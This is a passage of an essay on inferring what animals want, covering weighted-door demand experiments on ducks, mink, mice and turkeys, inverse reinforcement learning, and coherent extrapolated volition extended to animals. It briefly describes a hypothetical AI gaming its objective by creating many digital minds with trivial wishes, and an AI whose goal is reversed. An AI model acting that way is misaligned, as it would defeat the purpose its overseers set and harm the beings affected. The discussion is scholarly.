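The weight doubles every day, so logarithms to base 2 are convenient. With 100 g as the unit, the log weights are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The log visits to the pool are 3, 3, 2 and 2, and the best-fitting line has a slope of −0.4. Visits to the straw halve each time the weight doubles, which gives a slope of −1 over the first three days. The fourth day is excluded because there were no visits to the straw, and zero has no logarithm.

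If the points are joined with straight lines, consumer surplus is 800 + 1,200 + 1,600 = 3,600 for the pool and 2,400 + 2,400 + 1,600 = 6,400 for the straw. Total expenditure is 800 + 1,600 + 1,600 + 3,200 = 7,200 on the pool and 9,600 on the straw, with 3,200 on each of the first three days.

| Measure | Pool | Straw | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price elasticity | −0.4 | −1 | Pool |
| Reservation price | at least 800 g | 400 g | Pool |
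| Consumer surplus | 3,600 | 6,400 | Straw |
| Total expenditure | 7,200 | 9,600 | Straw |

The four measures split evenly. The duck goes in and out of the straw all day while the door is light, and both consumer surplus and total expenditure include all those low-effort visits. Dawkins criticised consumer surplus for this reason in 1990.

The choice of heaviest door also matters, because an experimenter who stops too early will underrate whatever the animal wants most. The duck was still visiting the pool four times a day at 800 g. If it had kept doing so up to 1,600 g, the area under the pool's curve would have grown by 3,200 and exceeded the straw's.

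The reservation price needs the fewest assumptions of the four. It depends on whether the animal did the work to reach the resource, not on whether a visit to a pool is comparable with a visit to some straw. But a strong duck will push a heavier door than a weak one, so the measure is safer for comparing one animal's wants than for comparing wants across animals.

### The mink study

The best-known demand experiment appears in Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough's *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (2001). Fur farms worldwide then produced about 30 million mink pelts a year. They kept mink in wire cages of about 90 × 40 × 30 cm, with a nest box, drinking water and a paste-like food. Wild mink patrol territories one to four kilometres long, use several nests and dive for prey. Opponents of fur farming said that caged mink must be frustrated. Defenders replied that farmed mink were healthy and bred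 well, so they had evidently adapted.

The researchers' manuscript, *The welfare of fur-farmed mink*, describes how they tried to settle the matter. Eight male and eight female mink, all raised on farms, each got an ordinary farm cage with free food. One-way doors led from it to seven more compartments, which contained:

- a pool about 1.5 m long and 0.5 m wide, with water 20 cm deep
- a raised platform at the top of a two-metre wire tunnel
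- new objects every day, such as packaging or a traffic cone
- a second nest site, made of hay in a wire box
- toys to chew and push around, such as tennis balls
- a plastic tunnel
- nothing at all, to show what the mink would pay for extra space

The entrance doors carried each of six weights for a week, from zero to 1.25 kg, more than a typical female mink weighs. The pool had the highest reservation price, the largest consumer surplus and the least elastic demand, and the mink spent the most total effort on it. These four measures can easily disagree, so their agreement on the pool is the best evidence in the study.

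The doors were a little too light. Most of the mink could push 1.25 kg and did so for several of the compartments, so the pool had no clear lead in the maximum weight they would push. The researchers later tested another 16 mink with doors of up to 3 kg and put the food behind its own door. The most these mink would push averaged 2.06 kg for food, 2.00 kg for the pool and about 1.3 kg for toys or a tunnel. They pushed 1.59 kg for a compartment with only a bowl of water, so interest in water itself does not fully explain the pool's appeal.

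Mason and colleagues also looked for signs of stress in mink that lost something they had been using. They locked seven males and seven females out of the pool, the hay nest, the empty compartment or the food, each for 24 hours, and measured the stress hormone cortisol in their urine. Cortisol rose by 50.0% (± 16.1) without food and by 33.8% (± 11.2) without the pool. It did not rise when the mink lost the nest, which they valued moderately, or the empty compartment.

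The manuscript's claim that the responses to losing food and losing the pool were indistinguishable is too strong. A test on 14 animals could hardly establish that increases of 34% and 50% are the same. The manuscript also reports t = 2.47 for the difference, and in a paired comparison of 14 animals anything above about 2.16 normally counts as significant, so either the figure or the conclusion appears to be a mistake. Exercise may also explain part of the rise in cortisol, since the mink whose activity increased most without the pool had the largest cortisol increases, with a correlation of 0.70. These problems don't undermine the more modest finding that losing the pool affected the mink's bodies and losing an empty compartment did not.

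### Thirsty mice and hungry turkeys

Most demand experiments isolate the animal, and isolation may change what it wants. Kahnau, Jaap and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the value of preferred goods based on consumer demand*, avoided this by housing 12 female mice as a group and letting them go one at a time through a gate into a cage with drinking corners. In one corner, a mouse had to poke a sensor with its nose to open a door and drink for ten seconds, and the number of pokes required rose by one each day. A neighbouring corner offered another drink, always for a single poke. The table gives most of the results.

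| Drink with a rising price | Drink for one poke | Most pokes paid | Price elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Bitter quinine solution | 64 or more | −0.23 |
| Apple juice | Water | 22 | −1.52 |
| Water | Sour acid solution | 22 | −1.35 |
| Almond milk | Water | 18 | −1.62 |
| Sugar solution (0.4 mM) | Water | 13 | −1.29 |
| Water | Salt solution | 7 | −1.75 |
| Water | Water | 7 | −0.79 |

Ten of the 12 mice were still making 64 pokes to avoid quinine when the experiment stopped. That result is clear whether demand is measured by its elasticity or by the most pokes a mouse would make, but the two measures disagree on other results. Almond milk was more of a luxury, judging by elasticity, than water that a mouse could have had for one poke in the next corner, yet the mice would make far more pokes for the almond milk. This is probably because they drank a great deal of almond milk when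 it took few pokes to get, so their consumption had further to fall.

The results for the sugar solutions are a reason for caution about simple choice tests. In the team's earlier choice tests, mice ranked a weak sugar solution above water and a solution twice as strong below water. In the demand experiment, they made up to 13 pokes to get the stronger solution, but hardly more for the weaker one than for plain water.

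Most farmed turkeys live on their own droppings. In *Are Turkeys (Meleagris gallopavo) Motivated to Avoid Excreta-Soiled Substrate?* (2020), Monckton, van Staaveren and colleagues used weighted doors to test whether turkeys mind this. They kept 24 hens in six pens, each with a door between a home side with soiled litter and a second side. The floor of the second side was covered with fresh shavings, soiled shavings, soiled shavings treated with a chemical that reduces ammonia, or bare rubber mats. In another condition, the pen's only feed was behind the door. The door carried an extra 0%, 20% or 40% of a bird's body weight.

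Every turkey pushed the heaviest door for feed, and the birds visited the feed 88 times in all. They visited each kind of floor about 29 times and showed no preference for fresh shavings. These results don't establish that turkeys are indifferent to what they stand on. Extra weight on the door had no detectable effect on whether a bird went through, so it was hardly a measure of how much the bird wanted what was behind it. The turkeys also visited the soiled shavings even though they had the same material at home, which suggests that they went through the door mainly for a change of surroundings.

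Feed is a demanding standard of comparison, but animals will work as hard for some other things. In 2017, Marina von Keyserlingk and colleagues reported that dairy cows worked as hard to get to pasture as to get to fresh feed.

### What the price leaves out

All these measures assume that animals would rather avoid work, which is sometimes false. When Kahnau and colleagues offered water in both corners, more than half of the mice made seven pokes for a drink in one corner when a single poke was enough in the other. Researchers have seen many species work for food while the same food was freely available, which they call contrafreeloading. Kahnau and colleagues suggest that laboratory mice have so little to do that they welcome a task for its own sake, and propose treating the first seven pokes as a baseline. The empty compartment in the mink study provided a similar baseline, since it measured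 how hard a mink would work just to have somewhere to go.

The result also depends on what experimenters count. As the doors got heavier, the first 16 mink visited the pool less often but stayed longer each time, so their demand for it fell when measured in visits but not when measured in total time. Some experimenters fix the length of each visit, but a mink may get something from a minute with food and nothing from a minute in a pool. It can also be unclear what deters an animal. Making 64 pokes took a mouse about a minute in the corner, compared with 16 seconds for one, and a busy animal might mind the delay more than the effort.

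Animals will also work harder for something that has no substitute. The turkeys had no other feed but plenty of other floor, which alone would make them push harder for feed. And the task has to make sense to the animal. In 1986 Dawkins and Beardsley trained hens to peck a key for food but could not get them to peck for litter. Other researchers later succeeded, so the early failure came from the pecking task and had little to do with how much hens value litter.

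Animals may work to get things that are bad for them. Kahnau, Habedank and colleagues note that many animals strongly like saccharin, which contains no energy, and that some choose alcohol even though it harms them. By the last week, 13 of the 24 turkeys had signs of footpad dermatitis, a painful skin condition that damp litter promotes, and they still showed no preference for fresh shavings. A farmer who relied on their choices alone would leave the litter as it was.

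An animal that works to get something may not suffer without it. It may easily find a substitute, or the thing may be a treat it hardly misses. On the other hand, Dawkins pointed out that an animal can badly need to do something that no longer helps it survive. A caged bird with plenty of food has no reason to migrate in autumn, but its urge to do so may be strong enough to make it suffer.

Researchers have argued for more than two decades over whether mink need to swim. Kornum, Röcklinsberg and Gjerris (2017), in *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science*, found that demand experiments consistently show that mink value swimming water highly, but other kinds of study suggest the opposite, so some scientists doubt that mink need it. The behavioural evidence is mixed. In a 2009 meta-analysis, Mohaibes and colleagues concluded that a bath reduces stereotyped behaviour, the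 repetitive movements common in caged animals, though they qualified this in their paper's title, which ends with "but…".

Kornum and colleagues argue that lack of swimming water is a welfare problem, and that deciding which kind of evidence to rely on is a value judgment. The second point seems right about the fur industry's original argument. Good health and successful breeding show that a mink's body can cope with a cage, whether or not the mink spends its days wanting to get out. Anyone who thinks that wants and feelings matter has to consider the weighted doors, though someone who thinks that welfare consists of health can reasonably ignore them.

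The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reviewed the dispute in 2025. Its opinion, *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, links the lack of open water to four possible harms to farmed mink: restricted movement, too little stimulation, inability to explore or forage, and inability to play. According to a summary by the European veterinary federation FVE, EFSA concluded that current cages do not prevent or substantially reduce the main welfare problems of animals on fur farms.

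### Choice tests on language models

Researchers have borrowed these designs for language models, which readily state preferences that may mean nothing. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, let three of Anthropic's Claude models move among four rooms of letters. One room held letters on topics the model had said it liked, and the other three held coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. When entry was free, Claude Opus 4 read an average of 4.6 letters on its favourite topics and about two of each other kind. Sonnet 4 had a similar preference, and Sonnet 3.7 had none. Opus 4 still read most in its favourite room when entry cost 20 coins there and 2 in the room with the criticism. When entering the criticism room instead earned 20 coins and entering the favourite room earned 2, both Sonnet models switched to criticism, and Opus 4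 read only slightly more in its favourite room (3.6 letters to 3.3). The models were not told what the coins were for, and Opus 4 often misjudged how many it had, so these prices are harder to interpret than a weighted door. Tagliabue and Dung are unsure whether they measured welfare. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models picked the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. When choosing between questions, the more capable models had fewer circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. But consistent choices do not show that a model cares about the outcome. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes a budgeting test in which GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, made more consistent choices than human subjects. Zhou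 and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, could predict about 94% of seven models' choices between outcomes from a single ranking for each model and topic, but found no reliable sign that the models worked harder for the outcomes they ranked higher.

### Which policy questions an animal can answer

Choice and demand experiments work best for questions about an animal's immediate surroundings. If a new rule requires farmers to add one thing to a mink cage, the experiments support adding a pool rather than a tennis ball, and the comparison with food suggests that the pool is more than a luxury. In the wetland, someone could let ducks choose between a wet field and a dry one, or between tall reeds and cut ones, and then make them work for the one they chose. The ducks could also reveal preferences that depend on each other, such as wanting tall reeds only where the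 water is deep, if the experimenter built a pen for each combination. But each added detail would double the number of pens, from four for two details to more than a million for twenty.

The animal has to be able to try each option and get what it chose soon afterwards, which rules out much public policy. A duck cannot try a one-in-ten risk of drought, or the wetland as it will be in thirty years, after the channels have silted up. Nor can it show whether the town should pay for new sluices by raising taxes or by closing the library. An experiment on the ducks also cannot show how their gains compare with the resident's losses. Comparing how heavy a door a duck will push open with the value of a building plot requires a common scale for different minds.

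European policy on fur farming depended largely on concerns about disease and invasive species, which can't be resolved by measuring a mink's willingness to push a door. Apelblat (2026) reported in *European Commission delays proposal on fur ban amid Ombudsman inquiry on transparency* that, before the Commission responded to a citizens' petition for a fur-free Europe, disease experts urged it to ban fur farming because viruses can spread and adapt among the animals and then infect people. Denmark decided to close its remaining mink farms after the EU listed the American mink as an invasive species in 2025, according to the campaign group Species Unite's *Once the world's leading producer, Denmark will end mink fur farming*.

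On 9 December 2026 the Commission called on member states to support a voluntary phase-out of fur farming. By the end of 2033 it will assess whether fur farming in the EU has ceased, and if it has, it will propose a ban on producing, selling and importing farmed fur (B.T.'s *EU-Kommissionen opfordrer til frivillig udfasning af pelsdyravl*, 2026). The weighted-door experiments are good evidence that a mink with a pool has more of what it wants than a mink without one. But the main effect of a phase-out is that fewer mink are bred, and these experiments can't test whether a mink would prefer life in a cage to never having lived.

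## Inferring goals from imperfect behaviour, and what an agent would want if it knew more

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from a whole course of behaviour to the goals that best explain it. In choice tests and demand experiments, an experimenter arranges the options, but IRL can use the choices a wild duck makes on its own. Many of the duck's actions are only steps towards something else, so they need to be interpreted together. If it crosses an exposed mudflat every morning to reach a reedbed, someone who saw only its footprints might conclude that it likes mud.

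Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes its name from reinforcement learning, in which a programmer gives a computer a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, and the computer learns to act in ways that earn a high total score. IRL starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, meant it for modelling how animals and people learn and for building machines that can do a task well. Engineers have since used IRL to learn from skilled drivers how self-driving cars should behave on unfamiliar roads, according to the survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

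### From behaviour to goals

Applied to ducks, the method has four steps:

1. Describe the situations a duck can be in, the actions open to it and where each action is likely to lead.
2. Record what the duck does.
3. Assume a model of how the duck chooses, given its goals.
4. Work out how well each candidate reward function, combined with that model, predicts the record, and keep the best.

Researchers usually limit the candidates by describing each situation with a few features, such as water depth, cover and distance from people, and assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of them. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a standard way to find the weights. The method is to look for weights that would lead an ideal chooser to encounter, on average, the same depth, cover and distance as the real duck.

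Most of the difficulty lies in the third step. Ng and Russell's original method picked the reward function under which the observed behaviour beat every alternative by the widest margin, which suits an expert who hardly ever slips. Most later work assumes noisy choice instead. The agent usually picks the better option but sometimes picks the worse one, and mistakes become rarer as the difference between the options grows. For two options x and y with utilities u(x) and u(y), the chance of choosing x is

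P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

The number β measures how steadily the agent follows its preferences. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at a very high β it almost always takes the better option. For a sequence of actions, the model makes the chance of each route proportional to the exponential of its total value. A reedbed at the end of a route can therefore explain why a duck walks across mud.

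Suppose a duck goes to pond x rather than pond y on 73 mornings out of 100. The best-fitting value of β(u(x) − u(y)) is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1. The record determines only this product. The duck could be steady with a slight preference (β = 10 and a utility difference of 0.1) or erratic with a strong one (β = 0.1 and a difference of 10), and in either case it would choose x about 73% of the time.

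Adding a third pond, z, helps a little. If the duck chooses y over z on 88 mornings out of 100, the product of β and the gap between y and z is about 2. If β stays the same, that gap is twice the gap between x and y, so the duck should choose x over z about 95% of the time, which an observer can check. But β may change. If the duck chooses x over y only 62% of the time at dusk, the product for that pair has halved, either because x is less attractive in the evening or because the duck can't see well. And since each animal has its own β, the method doesn't put two ducks' utilities on a common scale, let alone those of a duck and a resident.

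### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

Even if β is known, different reward functions can predict identical behaviour. Suppose one reward function fits the behaviour of ducks that start each day on open water, with reeds to the north. A second function is the same, except that it adds five points when a duck swims north into the reeds and subtracts five when it swims back out or is still there at nightfall. These changes cancel by the end of any possible day, so both functions predict exactly the same behaviour.

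The general form of this change is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

where r(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, s′ is the next situation, E is an average over where the action might lead, and γ is the weight the agent gives to the next moment compared with this one. Φ can be any function of the situation. In the example γ is 1, and Φ is −5 in the reeds and 0 elsewhere.

Several recent papers establish how far this ambiguity goes. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that a noisy chooser's behaviour depends only on differences between the actions available in each situation, and that any two reward functions that produce the same behaviour are related by the formula above. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite lists of situations to continuous ones, such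 as a duck's position on a lake, and adds that behaviour reveals nothing about rewards in situations that never arise. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit a given pattern of noisy choice.

A researcher can pick one reward function from the set by convention, for example by fixing the reward of one action at zero. This gives a unique answer, but not necessarily the duck's actual reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) compares the conventions that economists and computer scientists use.

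This matters when the town changes the landscape. If it moves the reeds to the south bank, the five points for swimming north no longer cancel out, and the altered function wrongly predicts that ducks will keep heading north. Watching ducks in several wetlands reduces the problem. The *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* survey cites a 2022 proof that if actions lead to sufficiently different results across the observed environments, the inferred reward will carry over to a new environment, even if researchers cannot determine that reward completely.

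### The duck that avoids a safe pond

All these results assume that the researcher knows how the agent turns goals into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which is everything that turns goals into behaviour, including false beliefs, bad habits and lapses of attention. A pair (p, R) fits if the planner, given that reward, produces the observed behaviour. They also suppose that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

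Suppose the town digs a new pond to replace part of the wetland. It has plenty of food and no foxes, but the ducks keep away from it. Here are five explanations:

| What the duck wants | How it chooses | What would help the duck |
|---|---|---|
| Food and safety | Sensibly, but it wrongly takes the pond to be dangerous | Getting it used to the pond |
| To be anywhere but this pond | Sensibly | Keeping its old home |
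| Nothing | By fixed habit | Nothing |
| To do exactly what it already does | By taking the most rewarding action at each moment | Nothing, since it already has all it wants |
| Hunger and danger | By always taking what it believes it wants least | Removing the food and bringing in foxes |

All five predict the same behaviour, though most people would dismiss the last three at once. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. They also apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how badly a helper can do when it can't identify an agent's goals. Whatever the helper does, there is some possible reward function under which it falls short of the best outcome by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

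When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a planner and a reward needs only a few more instructions to produce the behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The third and fourth explanations in the table come close to this minimum, because each can be produced by adding a line or two to the shortest program for the behaviour. The fifth is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses both the goals and the planner.

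They then argue that the explanation people would accept is probably more complex than this minimum, because it has to specify exactly where the agent goes wrong. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human goals would have to specify how much of each price is bias. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and individuals sometimes change their minds about it.

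This last step is a conjecture and the weakest part of the argument. An explanation can be very complex and still be the shortest program for the behaviour. If ducks do pursue food and safety with a small brain and a few crude rules, describing those rules might be the most compact way to predict what ducks do, and simplicity would then favour that description over the third and fourth explanations. But it would still be hard to rule out the fifth on grounds of simplicity. A program that maximises reward is no shorter than one that minimises cost, so we can't tell from the program's length whether a number inside it stands for something the duck likes or hates.

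### Which assumptions to add

People constantly judge each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, and that they cannot have learned these from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare their result with David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further premises. For example, almost everyone assumes that ducks don't want to starve, which rules out the fifth explanation but not the second.

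One reply is to build particular weaknesses into the planner. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues modelled short-sighted planning and a kind of impatience that makes people reverse their plans as a temptation gets closer, and inferred these weaknesses together with the preferences. This works better when an agent repeats the same mistake than a model of plain noisy choice, which treats a repeated mistake as a preference. But researchers have to know which weaknesses to look for, and they know fewer of them for ducks than for people.

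Another reply is to learn from cases where the goal is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes recording behaviour on tasks with known rewards and training a program to infer rewards directly from behaviour, because inference from behaviour alone can fail badly when the assumed model of choice is slightly wrong. For the wetland, researchers could record how ducks behave when they are hungry near food or when a fox is close, and train the program on those cases. This still requires normative assumptions, since somebody has to say what the hungry duck wants, but that is much easier to judge than why ducks avoid a pond. The program would have to work just as well in the harder case, and nobody could check directly whether it did.

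The same difficulty affects research on other animals. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) tests a method for inferring rewards that change over time, first in simulated worlds and then on mice in a maze. The researchers can check the inferred rewards against the true ones only in the simulations, because a mouse's true rewards are unknown.

Observers can also look inside the agent. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a strong poker hand and matches Bob's bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. These goals are opposites, but either would explain her bet. Observers could tell which goal she has by finding out whether her brain relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but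 only if they knew what the parts of her brain represent. For ducks, a rise in stress hormones near the new pond would be evidence of fear rather than habit, much as the rise in cortisol was evidence in the case of the mink shut out of their pool. That inference needs a normative assumption too, that stress is usually a sign of something the animal wants to avoid.

An observer who can also influence the agent has to be especially careful not to mistake the effects of that influence for the agent's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they love the product. Similarly, a town that feeds its ducks in a car park could wrongly conclude that they gather there because they like tarmac.

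### What people would want if they knew more

If the first explanation in the table is right, the ducks' choices are a poor guide to what they would choose if they knew the new pond was safe. An extrapolated preference is what an agent would want if it knew more and reasoned better. The best-known theory of such preferences is about people and comes from a proposal about what a future AI far more capable than humans should do.

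In Yudkowsky (2004), *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would not help him. What he wants, in the sense that matters to a helper, is box B. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should do for humanity roughly what a good helper does for Fred, and act on what people would want under four changes:

- They know more, as Fred would if he saw inside the boxes.
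- They think faster and better, and so find a simpler way to get what they are after.
- They are more like the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the killing is left out.
- They have "grown up farther together", so the extrapolation includes what they would learn from each other.

The AI would make these changes to models of people's minds, not to the people themselves, and would act only where the results agree strongly enough. A firm and clear preference of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one of 60%. Yudkowsky names three things that should make the AI more cautious. Spread is how unpredictable it is what a person would come to want, muddle is self-contradiction, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now.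 All three should weaken the case for doing something more quickly than they weaken the case for preventing something. If humanity's wishes prove too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should stop rather than guess.

He set much stricter limits on people extrapolating each other's wishes. He thought a friend should go no further than Fred would readily agree to after an explanation, because people are bad at such predictions and too fond of running other people's lives. He noted that society makes exceptions, such as for parents and their children.

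Infants were hard even for the AI to extrapolate, because a six-month-old has no aim of becoming an adult. A procedure that used only the infant's own mind might produce what Yudkowsky calls a "super-infant". He preferred to let the extrapolated wishes of everyone else, who want babies to grow up, influence the result. His proposal left animals out of the first round, but the extrapolated majority could later decide whether to admit chimpanzees.

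### Including animals directly

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which contains Yudkowsky's later account of the idea, gives three reasons for leaving other mammals out of the extrapolation. First, including them might be a moral mistake that is hard to undo, and if including them is right, extrapolated humans will choose to do so anyway. Second, extrapolated animals might want very strange things, such as to rule as gods over other, suffering animals. Third, since people disagree about animals, it is fairer for those who care about them to use some of their own influence to protect them. A small minority should be enough, because few people would gain much from cruelty in a world with such a powerful AI.

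The account concedes that the first two reasons would equally justify extrapolating only the people who build the AI. The case for including everyone else therefore depends mostly on the third reason, and on the claim that people could accept "everyone now alive" as a boundary without a fight. But the account also includes small children and uncontacted tribes, who cannot fight for a place. It argues that ignoring powerless living people would be unfair and that they will have to live in the future the AI shapes, but both points are also true of a duck. A reader's comment on Arbital disputes the boundary too, arguing that other people could propose counting every creature that can be extrapolated, counting everyone who has ever lived, or weighting people by their present power, and that none of these is so obviously right that supporters of the others would give way.

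Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposed extrapolating all sentient beings. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Include every being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, which covers animals and possible future digital minds (conscious programs).
2. Build a detailed model of each mind.
3. Improve the models' knowledge and reasoning, without touching the beings themselves.
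4. Find what the improved models would agree on, and act on it.
5. When new sentient beings come into existence, include them and repeat.

The fifth step stops the AI from making its task easier by creating vast numbers of digital minds with trivial wishes, satisfying them and neglecting everyone else. It could do this if it had to satisfy whoever would exist after its action. Under Moret's rule, the beings who already exist decide whether to create such minds, knowing that any newcomers will share in later decisions.

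The main argument for including animals is an analogy with excluding people. If the AI extrapolated only men's wishes, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it, these people might on reflection come to care about everyone else as much as themselves, but nobody left out would want to depend on that. Moret argues that animals are in a worse position because people tend to care less about those unlike them and have caused animals immense suffering for the pleasure of eating them. Digital minds might be worse off still, since they could be easy to copy and their suffering might be hard to detect. An AI that followed only human wishes might spread wild animals to other planets or run simulations full of suffering minds. The victims' own wishes, if counted, would weigh heavily against this.

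The analogy gives a good reason to count animals' interests directly, but a much weaker one to extrapolate what animals would want if they knew more. This is because Moret's argument relies almost entirely on the wish not to suffer, which real animals already have.

One of the three objections Moret answers is that predators might pass violent goals on to the AI. Moret replies that their victims would be included too, and that no desire is stronger than the desire to escape extreme suffering. That is plausible for the worst outcomes, but it leaves open what the AI should do about an ordinary fox that eats ducks. A related worry is that ants or dust mites would dominate because there are so many of them. In an online discussion, Moret replied that extrapolated ants might not want what ants want now, and might wish to raise real ants to superhuman abilities. This reply makes the outcome harder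 to predict, so it is unlikely to reassure people who worry about being outvoted.

Another objection is that most people would vote against the plan, so carrying it out would be undemocratic. Moret replies by appealing to the all-affected principle. If having interests at stake entitles someone to a say, a vote among humans alone cannot settle who is entitled. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made the remaining objection, which was to the original, human version. He argued that after ten million steps of improvement, humanity's values would be so unlike its present ones that adopting them would amount to replacing humanity. Moret answers that only the models change, and that wiser models would have no reason to want the originals replaced.

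Despite these replies, Moret is unsure whether anyone should attempt the plan. Opponents might react in ways that leave animals worse off. An AI built to care about digital minds might create a great many of them and then misjudge their suffering. Or an error might reverse the goal, so that the AI does the opposite of what every sentient being wants. The fifth explanation of the duck illustrates how such a reversal could happen even without a programming error, since an AI that relied only on behaviour and simplicity could conclude that an animal wants the opposite of what it does want.

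### What a duck could learn

Ducks can learn about the new pond by spending time there. Someone could scatter grain around it for a week, let the ducks discover that nothing attacks them, and then stop. If they keep coming back without the grain, they were probably mistaken about the pond before, by their own standards. If they leave as soon as the grain runs out, the second explanation looks more likely. Like letting Fred look inside the boxes, this produces a preference that an observer can see.

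Agents can't learn some facts from experience, or can learn them only by suffering too much harm. A duck that learns this way that a pond carries botulism dies. In these cases, people can keep the duck's goals fixed and supply the facts themselves. If ducks avoid sickness whenever they can detect its causes, people can reasonably infer that this duck would avoid the infected pond if it knew. This inference depends on how well they have separated the duck's goals from its mistakes, so it needs all the assumptions that IRL needs. It also becomes less reliable as the facts become more remote. A duck has never shown any attitude to a drought thirty years from now, and people can translate a forecast of one into the duck's terms only as changes in food, cover and danger for ducks that haven't hatched yet.

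Ducks provide little basis for the other changes in Yudkowsky's list. People already weigh arguments, regret decisions and wish they were kinder, so an extrapolation can continue in a direction they have begun. There is no evidence that ducks wish to be different. To let a duck consider arguments, the modeller would have to choose which language and concepts to give it, and different choices might lead to different wishes. Moret replies that humans can't work out their own extrapolated wishes either, so humans and ducks both need improvement and the difference is one of degree. But a person provides some evidence about which improvements they would accept. Moret also argues that if the technology can model human minds, it can probably model simpler ones. That may well be true of predicting what a duck will do next, but a simple mind gives less guidance about what a wiser version of it should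 be like.

By Yudkowsky's measures, such a duck would have enormous spread. Its distance from the real duck would be as large as possible, because nobody can explain anything to a real duck. His rule would therefore give its positive wishes almost no weight. Its objections could still count for a great deal, because he wanted even unimaginably alien future selves to have a strong power to call a halt. They would count for less if different ways of extrapolating the duck led to different objections.

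Whether the extrapolated duck is still a duck depends on what makes an animal the same individual over time. Moret considers two kinds of theory. Under the first, an animal is a living organism and survives as long as its metabolism continues. A real duck could then become much cleverer and remain the same duck, but a computer model has no metabolism and can at most represent a duck. Under the second, an individual survives through psychological continuity. Drawing on Nick Bostrom's work, Moret suggests that an individual can survive great improvements if they come gradually, leave its old abilities intact, and preserve its memories, relationships and many of its basic desires. People would also have to consent to each step. Animals can't consent, so the philosophers Paez and Magaña instead require that the process not undermine the animals' control over their own lives.

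These conditions are about survival, and a model could meet the psychological ones and still be a bad guide to what the town should do. The real duck will keep its present desires, whatever the modelled duck comes to want. If the modelled duck wants clean water and tall reeds, the town could have learned that from the real one. If the modelled duck would rather have a library than reeds, building one would not help a real duck that needs somewhere to nest.

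## Deciding by movement, quorum and exit

A flock of ducks that leaves a pond together has made a collective decision. The ducks rarely all want to go at the same moment, so some must have left earlier than they wanted and others later. Biologists have found that many animal groups settle such differences by a kind of counting that doesn't require a ballot.

### Quorum rules

Under a quorum rule, a group acts once enough of its members signal readiness or start to act. Meerkats move to a new feeding patch after at least two of them, and usually three, have given a particular call, as Walker, King and colleagues report in *Sneeze to leave* (2017). A low threshold allows quick decisions, which helps when a predator is close, while a high one takes longer but draws on what more animals know. According to *The relative contribution of acoustic signals versus movement cues in group coordination*,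 researchers mostly use quorums to explain changes of activity, such as setting off, and majority rules to explain choices of direction. *Decision-making process during collective movement initiation in golden snub-nosed monkeys* describes how adult African buffalo cows face one way or another before the herd leaves for new grazing, and how the herd goes the way they faced most often.

Honeybees use a quorum to choose a nest. When a colony splits, a swarm of perhaps 10,000 bees hangs from a branch while a few hundred scouts search for a hollow. A scout that finds one comes back and performs a waggle dance, which is longer and livelier for a better site. Other scouts inspect the site before they dance for it. In 2001 Thomas Seeley and Susannah Buhrman offered swarms five nest boxes, four cramped ones of 15 litres and one of 40 litres. The swarm chose the large box in four of the five trials.

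The scouts start preparing the swarm for take-off once about 20 to 30 of them are at one site together, without waiting for unanimity. Seeley and Kirk Visscher tested this in 2004 by putting five equally good boxes side by side, which spread the scouts out without making the location any worse. The swarms took roughly twice as long to leave as they did with a single box. This is good evidence for a quorum, but the scouts all want a good home for the colony, so they are pooling information and have no conflict to settle.

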